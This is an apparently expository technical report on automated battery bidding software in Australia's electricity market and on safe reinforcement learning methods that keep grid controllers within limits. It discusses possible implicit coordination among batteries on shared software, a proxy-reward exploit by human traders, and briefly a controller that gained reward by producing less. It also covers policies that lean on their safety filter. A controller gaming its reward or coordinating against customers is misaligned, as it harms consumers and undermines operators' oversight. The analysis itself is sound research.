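Batteries with the same software tended to change their bids at the same times. In July 2025, the market operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, along with each battery's level on the previous day. After that, the correlation in the timing of bid changes between batteries in the same region rose from 0.22 to 0.35 for those with the same software, and stayed at about 0.04 for those with different software.

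If one supplier's forecast points to a shortage at 19:00, every battery using it has a reason to save energy for that hour, even if the software maximises each owner's profit separately. Similar behaviour is therefore not evidence of collusion. Eschenbaum shows in a simple model that shared forecasts can still harm customers. When one supplier serves more of the market, prices follow its forecast more closely, so they rise further in the hours when customers use the most electricity.

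The new information also helped batteries bid more efficiently. Eschenbaum altered a random sample of energy bids and calculated whether the owner would have earned more. The owner had missed a gain of more than $10 in 17.4% of the intervals tested before the new information was available, and in 3.7% afterwards.

### Re-clearing the market with altered bids

To find out whose profits the bids reflected, Eschenbaum recalculated individual auctions as though one battery had offered more energy at a lower price. The procedure was as follows:

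1. Estimate what the battery's stored energy would be worth later in the day, given its state of charge, the time, the price and conditions in the region.
2. Find power that the battery had offered just above the auction price, and move 10%, 25% or 50% of the relevant offer down to the price band in which the auction cleared.
3. Run the auction again with every other bid unchanged, using an open-source copy of the operator's dispatch program. The copy's prices differed from the real ones by a median of $0.05 per megawatt-hour.
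4. Calculate the change in profit for the battery's owner, and separately for other firms' batteries that use the same software in the same region. Both figures include the change in the value of energy left in the batteries.

If the owner would have gained, the original bid left money unclaimed. Eschenbaum then asks whether the bid makes sense once the other firms' losses count too. It does if

(owner's gain) + λ × (change in profit of other firms' batteries on the same software) ≤ 0

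where λ is the weight on the other firms' profits. At λ = 0, only the owner's profit matters. At λ = 1, a dollar earned by another firm's battery counts as much as a dollar earned by the owner's.

For example, suppose selling another 10 MW would have earned the owner $50 and cost the other firms $80 by lowering the price. At λ = 0 the total is $50, so the decision to hold back looks like a mistake. At λ = 1 the total is −$30, so holding back makes sense. Any λ of at least 0.625 would explain the decision. Across the sample, Eschenbaum squares every positive total, adds up the squares with weights that balance the sample, and chooses the λ that minimises the sum.

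The test needs at least two firms using the same software in the same region, with power on offer close to the auction price. Only Tesla's and Fluence's customers met these conditions. The final sample included 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries, and 49,481 altered bids between 16:00 and 22:00, when batteries have the most influence on the price.

### The 30% threshold

Eschenbaum found that the batteries were operated as if the profits of other firms using the same software counted almost as much as their owners' profits. This happened when one supplier's software controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the near-margin battery capacity, which is the battery power offered within one price band of the auction price. In that range, the estimate of λ, the weight on the other firms' profits, was at least 0.75 for both suppliers and mostly 1, and the 95% confidence sets excluded zero.

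Below 30%, counting the other firms' profits hardly helped explain the bids. Eschenbaum argues that the sample there was large enough to detect an effect of the same size, so he interprets 30% as a real threshold. Above 70%, too few intervals involved more than one owner to test this.

The threshold is less precise than it looks because each estimate combines intervals up to 10 percentage points on either side, so the estimate at 30% uses data from 20% to 40%. The share also counts only batteries. Gas and hydro plants compete in the same auctions, so 30% of near-margin battery capacity is a smaller share of the whole market.

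A λ of 1 also does not mean shared software explains everything the batteries did. The paper's chart of how much λ improves the explanation has a scale that ends at 30%, so most of the apparent missed profit, measured in squared dollars, remains unexplained even with the best value of λ.

### Other explanations for the restraint

Any battery that sells more can lower the price for all its competitors, so some group of competitors will always appear to benefit when it holds back. Eschenbaum therefore repeated the test with 500 placebo groups of batteries that had other owners and other software, matched to the real group by number and installed capacity. None improved the explanation as much as the batteries that shared the software, which gives a p-value of 0.002 for each supplier.

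This is the paper's strongest evidence that the software matters, but the match may be imperfect. When the price falls, a battery's loss depends on how much it is selling at that moment, and installed capacity is only a rough guide to that. Batteries with the same software behave similarly, so they may often be selling at the same time. They would then lose more than the placebo group from a lower price, even if the software did not account for their losses. Matching the groups by actual output would be a stricter test.

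The test uses the price that actually occurred, so hindsight could also make a good decision look like a mistake. If that explained the effect, it would be weakest for bids submitted just before the auction, when forecasts are most accurate. Instead, the effect was strongest for bids submitted within 15 minutes of the auction and disappeared for bids submitted more than an hour ahead.

An owner may also have costs that the data omit, such as extra battery wear or a private contract. Eschenbaum calculated how large such a cost would have to be to explain the bids as well as λ does. He compared it with $11 per megawatt-hour, the largest change in his estimates of the value of stored energy when he varied the numerical method. For Tesla's software, the required cost was $16 in one of the four ranges of market share and $59 in another, and no fixed cost was enough in the other two. For Fluence's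 software, the required costs in the four ranges were $8, $11, $15 and $28.

The paper concludes that the required cost exceeds the $11 benchmark in every range, but two of the four Fluence figures do not. All four are small in practical terms, at 0.8 to 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a modest error in the cost of battery wear could account for much of the Fluence result, though it would not by itself explain why the placebo groups did worse. The case against Tesla's software is stronger on this check.

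None of these tests identifies the software's objective. A high λ could come from code that maximises the combined profit of all a supplier's customers, or from default settings or forecasting errors that happen to make several batteries hold back together. Distinguishing these causes would require access to the code, the owners' settings and the inputs to each bid. The result also does not show that reinforcement learning leads to collusion in practice, as it sometimes appears to among simulated sellers, because Fluence says it does not use the method and Tesla has not said whether it does.

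### The estimated cost to consumers

Eschenbaum estimates that the restraint cost consumers $5.5 million a year, with $3.1 million due to batteries using Tesla's software and $2.4 million due to batteries using Fluence's. For each interval in which the test found an effect, he took the altered bid that would have earned the owner the most and multiplied the resulting fall in price by the region's demand. The median fall was $1.28 per megawatt-hour and the average was $2.70.

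The market supplies roughly 200 million megawatt-hours a year. At the June quarter's average price of $74 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost nearly $15 billion. The estimated harm is about 0.04% of that cost, or less than 3 cents per megawatt-hour.

The true figure could be higher or lower. Eschenbaum considers the estimate conservative because it changes only one battery's bid at a time, while several batteries bidding independently could lower the price further. But the calculation also treats each interval separately, so it could overstate the cost by adding up price cuts without subtracting later increases. A battery that sells more at 18:00 has less left to sell at 19:00, and the price at 19:00 may then rise. The calculation also holds other bids fixed, which ignores how competitors would respond.

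The calculation excludes six days of sustained extreme prices, so it gives no estimate of harm on the days when a small amount of withheld power might matter most.

### What the suppliers and regulators say

Fluence's and Tesla's letters predate the study by about seven months, so neither addresses its findings. Fluence denies that algorithmic collusion is occurring in the Australian market. Its main economic argument is that a battery earns nothing from energy it fails to sell, so each owner has a strong incentive to bid competitively. That incentive is real, but in the study's cases of altered bids, the owner apparently could have earned more by selling and did not.

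The parties also disagree about who makes the decisions. Eschenbaum thinks owners rarely override the software because the calculations are so complex. In reply to similar claims in an earlier government review, Fluence says that traders choose the price bands, set limits and sometimes enter bids by hand. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) adds that when a trader changes the settings, this often triggers a rebid, which the algorithm then carries out. If traders using the same software tend to choose similar settings, some of the behaviour that Eschenbaum attributes to the software could come from people. Fluence's clearest example of human intervention is a set of volatile days in June 2025, when many batteries rebid less often than usual. Four of the six days that Eschenbaum excluded fell in that month, so his results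 may provide little evidence about the days when people intervened most.

Tesla maintains that Autobidder cannot coordinate with other systems without explicit human input. It accepts that independent checks of whether the algorithm bids independently for different owners could increase confidence, and it offers to help design them. Such checks could settle more than another study of public bids, provided the inspectors could examine the inputs and settings as well as the code.

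The Australian Energy Regulator's bulletin came out in the same month as the study but does not mention it. The regulator expects bids made through an outside supplier to reflect each owner's equipment, portfolio and commercial intentions. It also recommends keeping logs of the inputs, decision logic and output of each automated bid, which would be useful evidence for anyone repeating Eschenbaum's test. In March 2026, before the study appeared, the Justice and Equity Centre (JEC), an Australian advocacy group, used its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) to ask the regulator to monitor implicit collusion in AI bidding.

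Meanwhile, the growth of batteries has coincided with lower prices. The average wholesale price in the June quarter of 2026 was 47% lower than a year earlier. Batteries set the price in 36% of intervals, up from 17%, and the average price when they set it fell from $452 to $107. Record renewable output and milder weather also lowered prices. WattClarity's *Battery Storage* summarises an analysis by Franz David Schaefer, which found that the revenue of established batteries fell from $85.4 million in winter 2025 to $13.2 million in winter 2026. Such a fall would be surprising if batteries were colluding successfully across the whole market, but it is compatible with Eschenbaum's result, because new batteries can lower prices substantially while shared software keeps prices slightly higher than they would otherwise be.

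### Batteries that charge and run out together

Batteries that respond to the same price can interfere with each other, even if their operators have no interest in each other's profits. In the June quarter of 2026, average midday charging by Australia's large batteries was more than 1 GW higher than a year earlier, and their evening discharge grew by a similar amount. As in Hirth's simulations, a fleet this large can raise the price at which it charges.

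Batteries are already having a noticeable effect on midday prices. A Queensland-focused analysis in pv magazine Australia gives an average price of about $26 per megawatt-hour between 09:00 and 13:00 in the first quarter of 2026, double the $13 of a year earlier. Batteries set the price 61% of the time in those hours. Other daytime demand also grew, so batteries may not account for the whole increase. *The great big solar soak* (Leitch, 2026) reports the same overall pattern of rising midday prices and falling evening prices.

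This is mostly useful for the grid as a whole, because the batteries absorb solar power at midday and replace expensive gas in the evening. But home batteries responding to the same price could overload a local transformer.

Batteries can also run out together. On 26 and 27 January 2026, a heatwave raised temperatures in Adelaide to 44°C while faults elsewhere limited electricity imports into South Australia. Most of the state's large batteries could store at most two hours of output. Renew Economy's *Depleted batteries and very expensive gas* describes the Australian Energy Regulator's account of the event. Four batteries submitted several dozen rebids that withdrew power or raised its price, mostly because they were low on energy. Between 06:08 and 08:13 on 27 January, one battery withdrew up to 100 MW of cheap power. About 30 MW more might have avoided the most extreme prices.

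The price spikes over the two days added $63 per megawatt-hour to South Australia's average for the whole quarter. The account includes neither the batteries' control methods nor any suggestion that a learned policy was responsible. Better control might not have prevented the shortage, because a two-hour battery cannot cover a whole hot night. But the event shows how much an empty battery can cost others. A reward based on one battery's trading profit would include the sales that battery missed but not the higher price everyone else paid.

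### Car chargers and the random-delay rule

Simple timers can synchronise devices too. The EV Project, a large charging study funded by the US government in the early 2010s, recorded a sharp rise in home charging in San Diego at midnight, when the cheap night rate began. The drivers had set their cars or chargers to start at that time, so no learning was involved.

A sudden rise of this kind can disturb the frequency of the whole grid. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW start together, demand rises by 700 MW within seconds, which creates about the same shortfall as the failure of a large power station. In Great Britain, the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021 address this for new home and workplace chargers. By default, a charger must wait a random time of up to 10 minutes before it starts charging or changes its rate. Chargers must also allow the maximum delay to be extended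 remotely to 30 minutes, and the driver can cancel the delay.

With delays spread evenly over 10 minutes, the same 100,000 chargers add about 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. Demand still reaches 700 MW, because a car usually charges for hours.

The rule would therefore do little for the five-home street. If the five batteries followed it at the start of the cheap hour, the load would pass the transformer's 20 kW rating when the third battery started, after five minutes on average. It would reach 35 kW by the tenth minute and stay there for at least 50 minutes. Protecting the transformer requires delays about as long as the charging, or a limit on the street's total power.

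### A payment rule exploited by human traders

A market's payments can reward behaviour that its designers did not want, as human traders showed long before batteries bid automatically. In July 2013, a subsidiary of the bank JP Morgan agreed to pay US$410 million to settle a case brought by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the US energy regulator. The total was a $285 million penalty plus $125 million in returned profits. The case covered bids in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. The company admitted the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

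The traders made money from payments meant to keep power stations available. A station that starts up at the grid operator's request may sell too little electricity to cover its costs, so the operator pays the difference. In California, owners could register some of these costs at up to twice the estimated level. The traders offered electricity from ageing gas plants at very low or negative prices so that the auction would schedule the plants, and then collected the payments.

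Suppose a plant costs $10,000 to run for a day and its electricity sells for $6,000. Without the payment, the owner would lose $4,000 by running the plant, so the owner leaves it off. If the owner has registered a cost of $20,000, the operator tops up the revenue to that amount. Customers then pay $20,000 for electricity worth $6,000, and the owner makes a profit of $10,000.

In reinforcement learning terms, the payment was a proxy reward for reliable supply at low cost, and the traders found bids that earned high payments while making supply more expensive. A controller trained to maximise the same profit would have the same incentive, whether it used reinforcement learning or ordinary optimisation. California's grid operator changed its rules in 2011 to block some of the bids, but the traders switched to others.

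## Methods that keep a learned controller within limits

A controller trained with a fixed penalty for overloading a transformer will still overload it whenever the saving is larger than the penalty. Researchers have tried several ways to enforce limits more strictly. Some training methods measure violations separately from the reward and try to keep them below a set bound. Other methods add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. For voltage control, some designers restrict the mathematical form of the policy so that training cannot make it unstable.

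### Constraints on averages, probabilities and single steps

A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem in which the policy must also keep one or more separately measured costs below set bounds. For the five homes, the reward is then just the saving, and the cost in each step is the overload in kilowatt-hours:

C = max(0, L + a₁ + … + a₅ − 20)

The designer no longer has to put a price on overload, but must decide what kind of bound to place on C. Su and colleagues give three main forms for power systems. Over T steps, with ε as the permitted overload and ζ as the required probability, they are:

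- average: E[(C₀ + … + C_T₋₁) ÷ T] ≤ ε
- probabilistic: P(C₀ + … + C_T₋₁ ≤ ε) ≥ ζ
- every step: Cₜ ≤ 0 for every t

Suppose each day has one cheap hour, and the spread is 20p on 99 days out of 100 and 50p on the other day. The table compares three policies over 100 such days.

| Policy | Average overload per day | Days with an overload | Highest load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always charge within the rating | 0 kWh | 0 | 20 kW |
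| Charge fully on the 50p day only | 0.15 kWh | 1 | 35 kW |
| Exceed the rating slightly every day | 0.15 kWh | 100 | 20.15 kW |

An average bound of 0.15 kWh of overload a day allows all three policies. Charging fully on the 50p day earns the most, because a kilowatt-hour of overload is worth 50p on that day and 20p on any other. The best policy under this bound therefore uses the whole allowance in one hour at 35 kW, and the 99 days without overload keep the average within the bound. A rule that 99% of days must have no overload also permits that hour, but it forbids the daily 0.15 kW excess, which would probably do less harm. The every-step constraint forbids both the single hour at 35 kW and the daily excess.

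The definition of the cost also matters. If the designer bounds the average of load minus 20 kW, instead of the average overload, unused capacity offsets overloads. Three hours at 15 kW then cancel out one hour at 35 kW.

Most grid limits call for hard constraints, which must hold at every step. Su and colleagues include power balance, equipment ratings, storage capacity, some voltage limits and some stability conditions in this group. An average or probabilistic bound is a soft constraint, since the controller can break the limit and still comply. Soft constraints suit line and voltage limits that the grid can briefly exceed. The averaging period should match the equipment. A transformer heats up gradually, so an average over several minutes may be reasonable. A much longer average is unsuitable because 99 days of low load do not cool the transformer during an hour at 35 kW.

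### Multipliers that change during training

Lagrangian relaxation is the most common of these methods in power research, according to Su and colleagues. It replaces the fixed overload weight w with a multiplier λ that the training algorithm adjusts. The problem becomes

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − ε) ]

where J_R is the policy's expected saving and J_C its expected overload. Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first improves the policy for the current λ, then updates the multiplier:

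λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured overload − ε))

Here η sets the size of the change. The penalty for the next overload rises when overloads exceed the allowance and falls when they are below it.

Suppose the five-home controller trains only on ordinary days, with ε = 0 and η = 1p per kilowatt-hour, and the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier. With λ at zero, all five batteries charge fully and overload the transformer by 15 kWh, so λ rises to 15p. That is still below the 20p spread, so the batteries cause the same overload again and λ rises to 30p. The penalty now exceeds the spread, so the overload falls to zero and λ stays at 30p. This penalty prevents overloads on every training day. But if the designer then fixes λ and the spread jumps to 50p, full charging is again the best choice, as it was with the hand-picked 30p penalty.

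An allowance above zero makes the multiplier λ oscillate. With ε = 0.15 kWh, λ falls by 0.15p after each day without an overload. Once it drops below 20p, the controller overloads the transformer for one day, λ jumps by almost 15p, and about 99 days without an overload follow. The average overload equals the allowance, but the transformer still runs at 35 kW one day in a hundred.

Keeping the multiplier λ adjustable after deployment would help only partly. If λ were 30p when a run of 50p days began, the controller would overload the transformer on the first two days, before λ rose above 50p. Su and colleagues describe the method as easy to combine with many learning algorithms and suitable for large problems, but unable to guarantee that a limit holds.

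### Small policy changes and logarithmic barriers

In each round of training, constrained policy optimisation runs the current policy and estimates how a small change would affect the reward and the average cost. It then picks the change with the best predicted reward among those that keep the predicted cost within a set bound. It limits the size of each change because its estimates become unreliable for larger ones. If the policy already breaks the bound, the algorithm first reduces the cost. One variant makes the change that most improves the reward, then moves the result to the nearest policy that meets the bound.

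Su and colleagues place this method among those they consider able to satisfy hard constraints. Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues (2026), in *HetGPS*, describe it as regulating expected cumulative cost, which fits the procedure better because the method moves a whole policy to the nearest one with an acceptable average instead of correcting each action. If the five-home policy charges fully on 1% of days, it meets an average bound of 0.15 kWh, so the algorithm does nothing to prevent the overload on those days.

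Another method adds a logarithm to the reward that falls towards minus infinity as the limit approaches. Let c be the total charging power of the five homes. With 10 kW of other load, the controller could maximise

d × c + 20 × ln(10 − c)

The best charging rate is 9 kW at a 20p spread and 9.6 kW at 50p. Unlike a fixed penalty, the logarithm keeps the planned load below 20 kW at any spread, but it leaves some capacity unused on ordinary days. The actual load can still exceed 20 kW if the forecast is wrong. For example, if the controller charges at 9 kW and the other load turns out to be 12 kW, the transformer carries 21 kW.

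*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Grid Voltage Control* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) applies constrained optimisation and a barrier-based method to emergency load shedding, in which the operator disconnects customers to stop the voltage from collapsing. The paper reports that both methods recovered the voltage safely in simulations of a standard 39-node grid.

### Projecting each action onto the safe set

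Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the five-home policy proposes charging powers p₁ to p₅, the filter chooses the a₁ to a₅ that minimise

(a₁ − p₁)² + … + (a₅ − p₅)²

subject to 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 5 and L + a₁ + … + a₅ ≤ 20. When all five homes propose 5 kW and the other load is 10 kW, the total is 15 kW too high. The nearest safe action takes 3 kW from each, so every battery charges at 2 kW. The spread does not appear in this calculation, and the answer is the same at 20p, 50p or £9 per kilowatt-hour.

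The nearest safe action may not be the best one. The filter cuts all five households' allocations equally, even if one household needs the energy much more than the others. The policy can avoid this by proposing a better allocation, but only if it learns how the filter will change its proposals.

*Enforcing Policy Feasibility Constraints through Differentiable Projection for Energy Optimization* (Chen, Donti and colleagues, 2021) makes this possible by treating the projection as the last layer of the neural network. The training algorithm can then calculate how a change in the proposal affects the action the equipment carries out. In the five-home example, if the first home raises its proposal by 1 kW, its actual charging rises by 0.8 kW and each neighbour's falls by 0.2 kW. The policy can therefore learn that extra charging at one home reduces charging at the others.

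The first of two simulations tested the method on a heated 600 m² university space, which had to stay between 21.9°C and 25.5°C while people were there. The projection used a simple linear model of the building to check a plan for the next three hours. Because the plan had to be safe for all three hours, the controller heated the space before people arrived, although the conventional controller it had learned to imitate did not. The learned controller used 4% less heating than the best earlier learned controller. It also used about 8% less than a version with the same projection whose training ignored the projection's effect, although the ranges over repeated runs overlap. Some of the savings came from keeping the space near the bottom of the permitted range.

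The second simulation had 21 solar systems on a 37-node distribution network. The controller set each inverter's active and reactive power once a second to waste as little solar energy as possible. It caused no voltage violations in a week. A standard rule, under which each inverter adjusts its reactive power according to its own voltage reading, led to over-voltages 22% of the time.

The learned controller had an advantage over that rule because it could reduce solar output and received data from the whole network. No violations occurred with the projection, even when the neural network started with random weights, so the projection was responsible for safety. Learning only reduced wasted solar energy. After a day of training, the controller did as well as the projection's cautious limits allowed.

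### Shields, safety layers and barrier functions

A shield is a set of rules, computed before training, that specifies which actions are safe in each state. The designer writes down the forbidden states and a simplified model of how actions change the state. An algorithm then finds every state from which no action is certain to avoid a forbidden state, adds these to the forbidden set, and repeats until the set stops growing. In the remaining states, the shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system outside the set. For a home battery, a simple shield blocks charging when the battery is full and discharging when it is empty.

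A safety layer keeps a learned controller within limits by calculating a correction after the controller proposes each action, usually with a linear estimate of the action's effect. The layer can be independent of the learning algorithm. *SAVER* (2021), for example, describes a voltage regulation module that designers can add to most standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

Control barrier functions make a controller slow down as it approaches a limit. The designer chooses a function b(s) that is at least zero in every safe state. A filter then allows only actions for which

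b(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) × b(sₜ)

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose a 5 kWh battery must keep 1 kWh in reserve, so b is the stored energy minus 1. With α = 0.5, a full battery has b = 4 and must have at least b = 2 an hour later, so it can discharge no more than 2 kWh. In the next hour it can discharge no more than 1 kWh. The battery gets closer to its reserve but never goes below it, provided that the model predicts the stored energy correctly and an allowed action always exists. This is stricter than the logarithmic term described above, which influences training but does not check individual actions.

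### A filter in a steel plant

Production lines have especially strict limits on timing. *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids* (Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a steel plant with its own wind and solar supply. Each of three lines melts scrap in an electric furnace, refines it in a second furnace and then casts it. A batch that waits too long between stages is lost. Every five minutes, the controller decides which stages run and how much power the furnaces use, and it must finish 54 batches a day.

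The filter lists the on–off decisions that satisfy the timing limits. It shifts any probability the policy gave to other decisions onto permitted ones, favouring those that require the fewest changes. The table gives averages for 15 days not in the training data.

| Method | Electricity cost per day | Days on which the quota was met | Rate of process losses | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
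| Learned controller with filter | $29,423 | 100% | 0% | 0.18 ms |
| Learned controller without filter | | 0% | 72.1% | 0.11 ms |
| Fixed production pace | $57,946 | 100% | 0% | |
| Optimisation repeated every five minutes | $39,721 | 100% | 0% | 9.8 s |

With the filter, the controller went from never meeting its quota to always meeting it, and each decision took only 0.07 ms longer. The 25.9% saving over repeated optimisation is less convincing because, as in the microgrid study by Deng and colleagues, the planner looked only three hours ahead, while the learned controller could learn the pattern of a whole day from 400 days of training data. The planner's slower speed also matters little, since 9.8 seconds is about 3% of a five-minute interval.

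Without the filter, the controller gained reward during training by starting fewer batches, so its output fell. It had failed to learn the timing, and producing less reduced the losses from its mistakes. This looks like reward hacking, but completing the quota would have scored far better under the same reward, since the penalty for each missing batch was $25,000 and the filtered controller spent only about $545 on electricity per batch.

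### Voltage controllers that are stable by design

Keeping voltage within its band also requires stability, because a controller that reacts too strongly can turn a small deviation into a growing oscillation. Suppose that the voltage at one node is v volts away from its target, and the controller responds by changing reactive power by k × v. If each unit of reactive power moves the voltage by x volts, the next deviation is

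vₜ₊₁ = (1 − xk) × vₜ

If x is 0.5 and the first deviation is 4 V, then with k = 3 the deviations are 4, −2, 1 and −0.5 V, so the voltage settles. With k = 5, they are 4, −6, 9 and −13.5 V, so the deviations grow.

A Lyapunov function measures the distance from the desired state and must fall at every step. Here v² is the Lyapunov function, and it falls only if k is between 0 and 2/x, where 2/x is 4 in the example. A neural network can respond differently to small and large deviations, but if its response always opposes the deviation and stays less steep than 2/x, the system is stable whatever weights training produces.

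*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) extends this idea to a network in which each node has its own controller. It optimises the bounds on steepness to give the controllers more freedom than a uniform bound would, and proves that the voltages still converge exponentially. In simulations, the average cost was about 5% lower than with the uniform bound and 18% lower than with the best linear controller. Reinforcement learning without such bounds sometimes produced unstable controllers.

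The controllers in that study need no communication during operation. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) shows that communication widens the choice of policies. Without it, each controller's response must rise steadily with its own voltage deviation, whereas controllers that exchange data need only satisfy a similar condition as a group.

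Stability does not guarantee that the voltage stays within limits at every step. If the permitted deviation in the example were 3 V, the voltage with k = 3 would start outside the band and return one step later. The Lyapunov condition guarantees that the voltage returns but does not prevent the initial violation.

### Choosing between the methods

Su and colleagues compare these families using published work, without running them all on one task. They also cover Gaussian processes and robust reinforcement learning. Gaussian processes are statistical models that estimate how uncertain a prediction is, so a controller can avoid actions whose outcome might be unsafe. Robust reinforcement learning trains a controller against unfavourable conditions or a simulated opponent.

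| Method | Type of constraint it can satisfy | Main difficulty | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian multipliers | Soft | Needs tuning and can oscillate around the limit | Economic dispatch |
| Logarithmic barrier | Soft | Often too cautious | Frequency stability |
| Gaussian process | Soft or probabilistic | Heavy computation in large problems | Uncertain renewable output or demand |
| Robust learning | Soft or probabilistic, unless combined with hard limits | Sacrifices average performance | Extreme weather |
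| Projection | Hard | Needs an accurate description of the safe set | Tasks where the system is well understood |
| Shielding | Hard | Needs detailed knowledge in advance | Battery charging |
| Safety layer | Hard if the correction is exact | Linear estimates can be wrong | Voltage control |
| Lyapunov condition | Hard | Needs a suitable Lyapunov function | Voltage and frequency stability |

In this table, "hard" describes what a method can achieve with a correct model. Su and colleagues warn that projection, shielding and Lyapunov methods can allow brief violations on a real grid if the model is inaccurate. They recommend adding separate safety checks, fallback control and operating margins. They also suggest a logarithmic barrier for tasks with strict safety requirements, which is difficult to reconcile with their classifying it as soft, unless one of those added protections enforces the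 limit.

### A filter for thousands of electric cars

Wang and colleagues tested learned multipliers with and without a filter on the same task, which gives some idea of what each contributes. They simulated five overlapping parts of an Australian urban network, with between 200 and 3,218 electric cars. Every home has a car that can charge or discharge, and voltages should stay within 5% of nominal. One neural network, trained with soft actor-critic, sets each car's power using that car's own data and information about the nearby network.

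During training, a separate multiplier for each connection point penalised voltages that were outside the band or close to its edge. The target was for this to happen in no more than 1% of hours. After training, a filter checks the whole fleet's actions each hour:

1. A linear network model predicts the voltage at each home from the last measurement and the proposed charging.
2. If any prediction is outside the band, the filter calculates which changes in charging would bring it back.
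3. A second neural network estimates how serious the problem is and sets the largest change allowed for each car, between 20% and 35% of its full power.
4. A final set of rules makes sure that cars about to leave get enough charge, even if this reverses the filter's correction.

Over 100 test days, 3.93% to 7.74% of hourly voltage readings were outside the band without the filter, depending on the network. With the filter, 0.52% to 3.44% were, and at least 99% of cars left with enough charge. On a typical day in the largest network, the filter reduced the number of readings outside the band from 3,431 to 354. A filter that always allowed the largest change left 436 outside.

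The filter therefore prevented many violations but did not guarantee safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and give several reasons. The calculation in step 2 stops after ten rounds, even if some predicted voltages are still outside the band. The cap in step 3 may be too small for the problem, and the rules in step 4 can undo the correction. The filter also leaves no margin for errors in the network model.

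The results of multiplier training can also vary widely. In another comparison on the same networks, Wang and colleagues used a separate group of trained policies, which broke the voltage limits in only 0.001% to 0.058% of readings without any filter. These policies were safer than the filtered ones in the main test. A designer who relied on multipliers alone would need to test each trained policy thoroughly, because the training target does not show how safe the resulting policy is.

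### Inaccurate models and missing measurements

A filter can only prevent the violations that its model predicts. In the car-charging study, the linear model exaggerated the effect of charging on voltage, so Wang and colleagues multiplied the predicted effect by 0.31 when deciding whether the filter should act. Their simulation also did not enforce limits on the current through lines or transformers. On the five-home street, the same filter would allow 35 kW through the transformer if the voltages looked acceptable.

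Designers can deal with model errors by leaving a margin. In the solar simulation, Chen and colleagues used a linear approximation with a known maximum error and narrowed the permitted voltage range to allow for it. Their guarantee therefore held in a more realistic simulator, but the narrower range also wasted some solar energy that the network could have accepted.

In the five-home example, measuring the other load would help far more than slightly loosening the constraint. Suppose, as before, that this load is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 15 kW. Without a reading of it, the filter must leave a margin for the full 15 kW and allow only 5 kW of charging, which saves £1.00 on an ordinary day. Accepting a 1% chance of overload raises the charging to just 5.1 kW. With a live reading of the transformer's load, the homes could charge at 10 kW on average and save £2.00.

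Filters on a shared transformer also need data on how much charging the others will allow. Suppose five homes each have their own filter, and all the filters read a transformer load of 10 kW just before the cheap hour. Each calculates that there is room for its home to draw 5 kW, so together they allow the total load to reach 35 kW. Fixed quotas of 2 kW per home would be safe with 10 kW of other load, but would leave 8 kW unused if only one household wanted to charge.

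Sharing some data through the network operator is a compromise. In the solar simulation, a central network receives readings from every node and sends a summary to each inverter. Wang and colleagues hide each car's battery level and departure time from other households, but the operator supplies the network data. This reduces the exchange of private information, although they do not claim a formal privacy guarantee. The filter still has to evaluate the proposed charging of all the cars together.

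### When no action is safe

Sometimes every available action breaks a limit. If the other load on the five-home street reaches 22 kW, the transformer is overloaded even with all the batteries idle. The batteries might supply the 2 kW above the transformer's limit, but not if the controller had emptied them earlier. A filter that checks only the current hour would have let the controller empty them, because that broke no limit at the time.

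Planning further ahead reduces this problem. Chen and colleagues found that a three-hour plan was usually enough in their building simulation, but on some cold mornings three hours of full heating still left the space too cool. They suggest a longer plan could avoid this.

Paizulamu and colleagues instead prove that their steel plant always has a safe next action if it starts in a safe state. The proof requires that refining one batch takes no longer than melting the next, and that refining and casting one batch takes no longer in total than melting and refining the next. Both conditions hold for the plant, where the first pair of times is 30 and 40 minutes and the second is 60 and 70 minutes. The proof does not cover furnace breakdowns or guarantee that the plant meets its daily quota, which is only a term in the reward. When the researchers increased the forecast errors to 50%, output fell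 to about 50 batches on a few days.

Limits can also conflict. A car that must leave in an hour may need full charging power when the local voltage is already too low. Wang and colleagues' rules give priority to the driver, while Su and colleagues treat the driver's wish as a soft constraint and some voltage limits as hard. A filter needs an explicit order of priority for such cases, because otherwise the outcome depends on which rule runs last.

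### Policies that depend on their filter

A filter can make a bad policy look good. On the five-home street, a policy that always proposes 5 kW per battery has the same results as one that always proposes 2 kW, as long as the filter is working. If the filter fails, the 5 kW policy overloads the transformer by 15 kW, while the 2 kW policy does not overload it. Operators could not detect this difference in advance from records of the final actions, so they also need to log the original proposals.

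Training can reduce this dependence. Chen and colleagues penalise the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. Paizulamu and colleagues set a limit, κ, on the average correction and enforce it with a Lagrangian multiplier. They also prove that the policy proposes a forbidden action with probability at most n × κ, where n is the number of on–off decisions.

With a budget of 0.05, however, this bound may be too loose to be useful. The three lines have nine main machines, each with up to two batches to consider, so n could be as high as 18. The policy could then propose forbidden actions up to 90% of the time and still satisfy the bound. The measured probability fell substantially during training, which is better evidence than the bound. The filter still stays on in operation because only it guarantees that the plant follows its timing limits.

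Wang and colleagues added the filter after training their policy, so the policy could not learn to rely on the filter or to work well with it. On the typical day described above, the filter acted in nine of the 24 hours, and in those hours it changed the power of between 4.9% and 97.7% of the cars. When a filter changes nearly every action, the fleet's behaviour depends more on the filter's rules than on what the policy learned about prices.

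### Wrong goals within the limits

A low violation rate is not enough to show that a controller is useful. In the car-charging study, a central controller had virtually no voltage violations on the five Australian networks, but only 72% to 80% of cars left with enough charge. Its reward was also much lower than the other controllers', so the problem was poor learning, not reward hacking.

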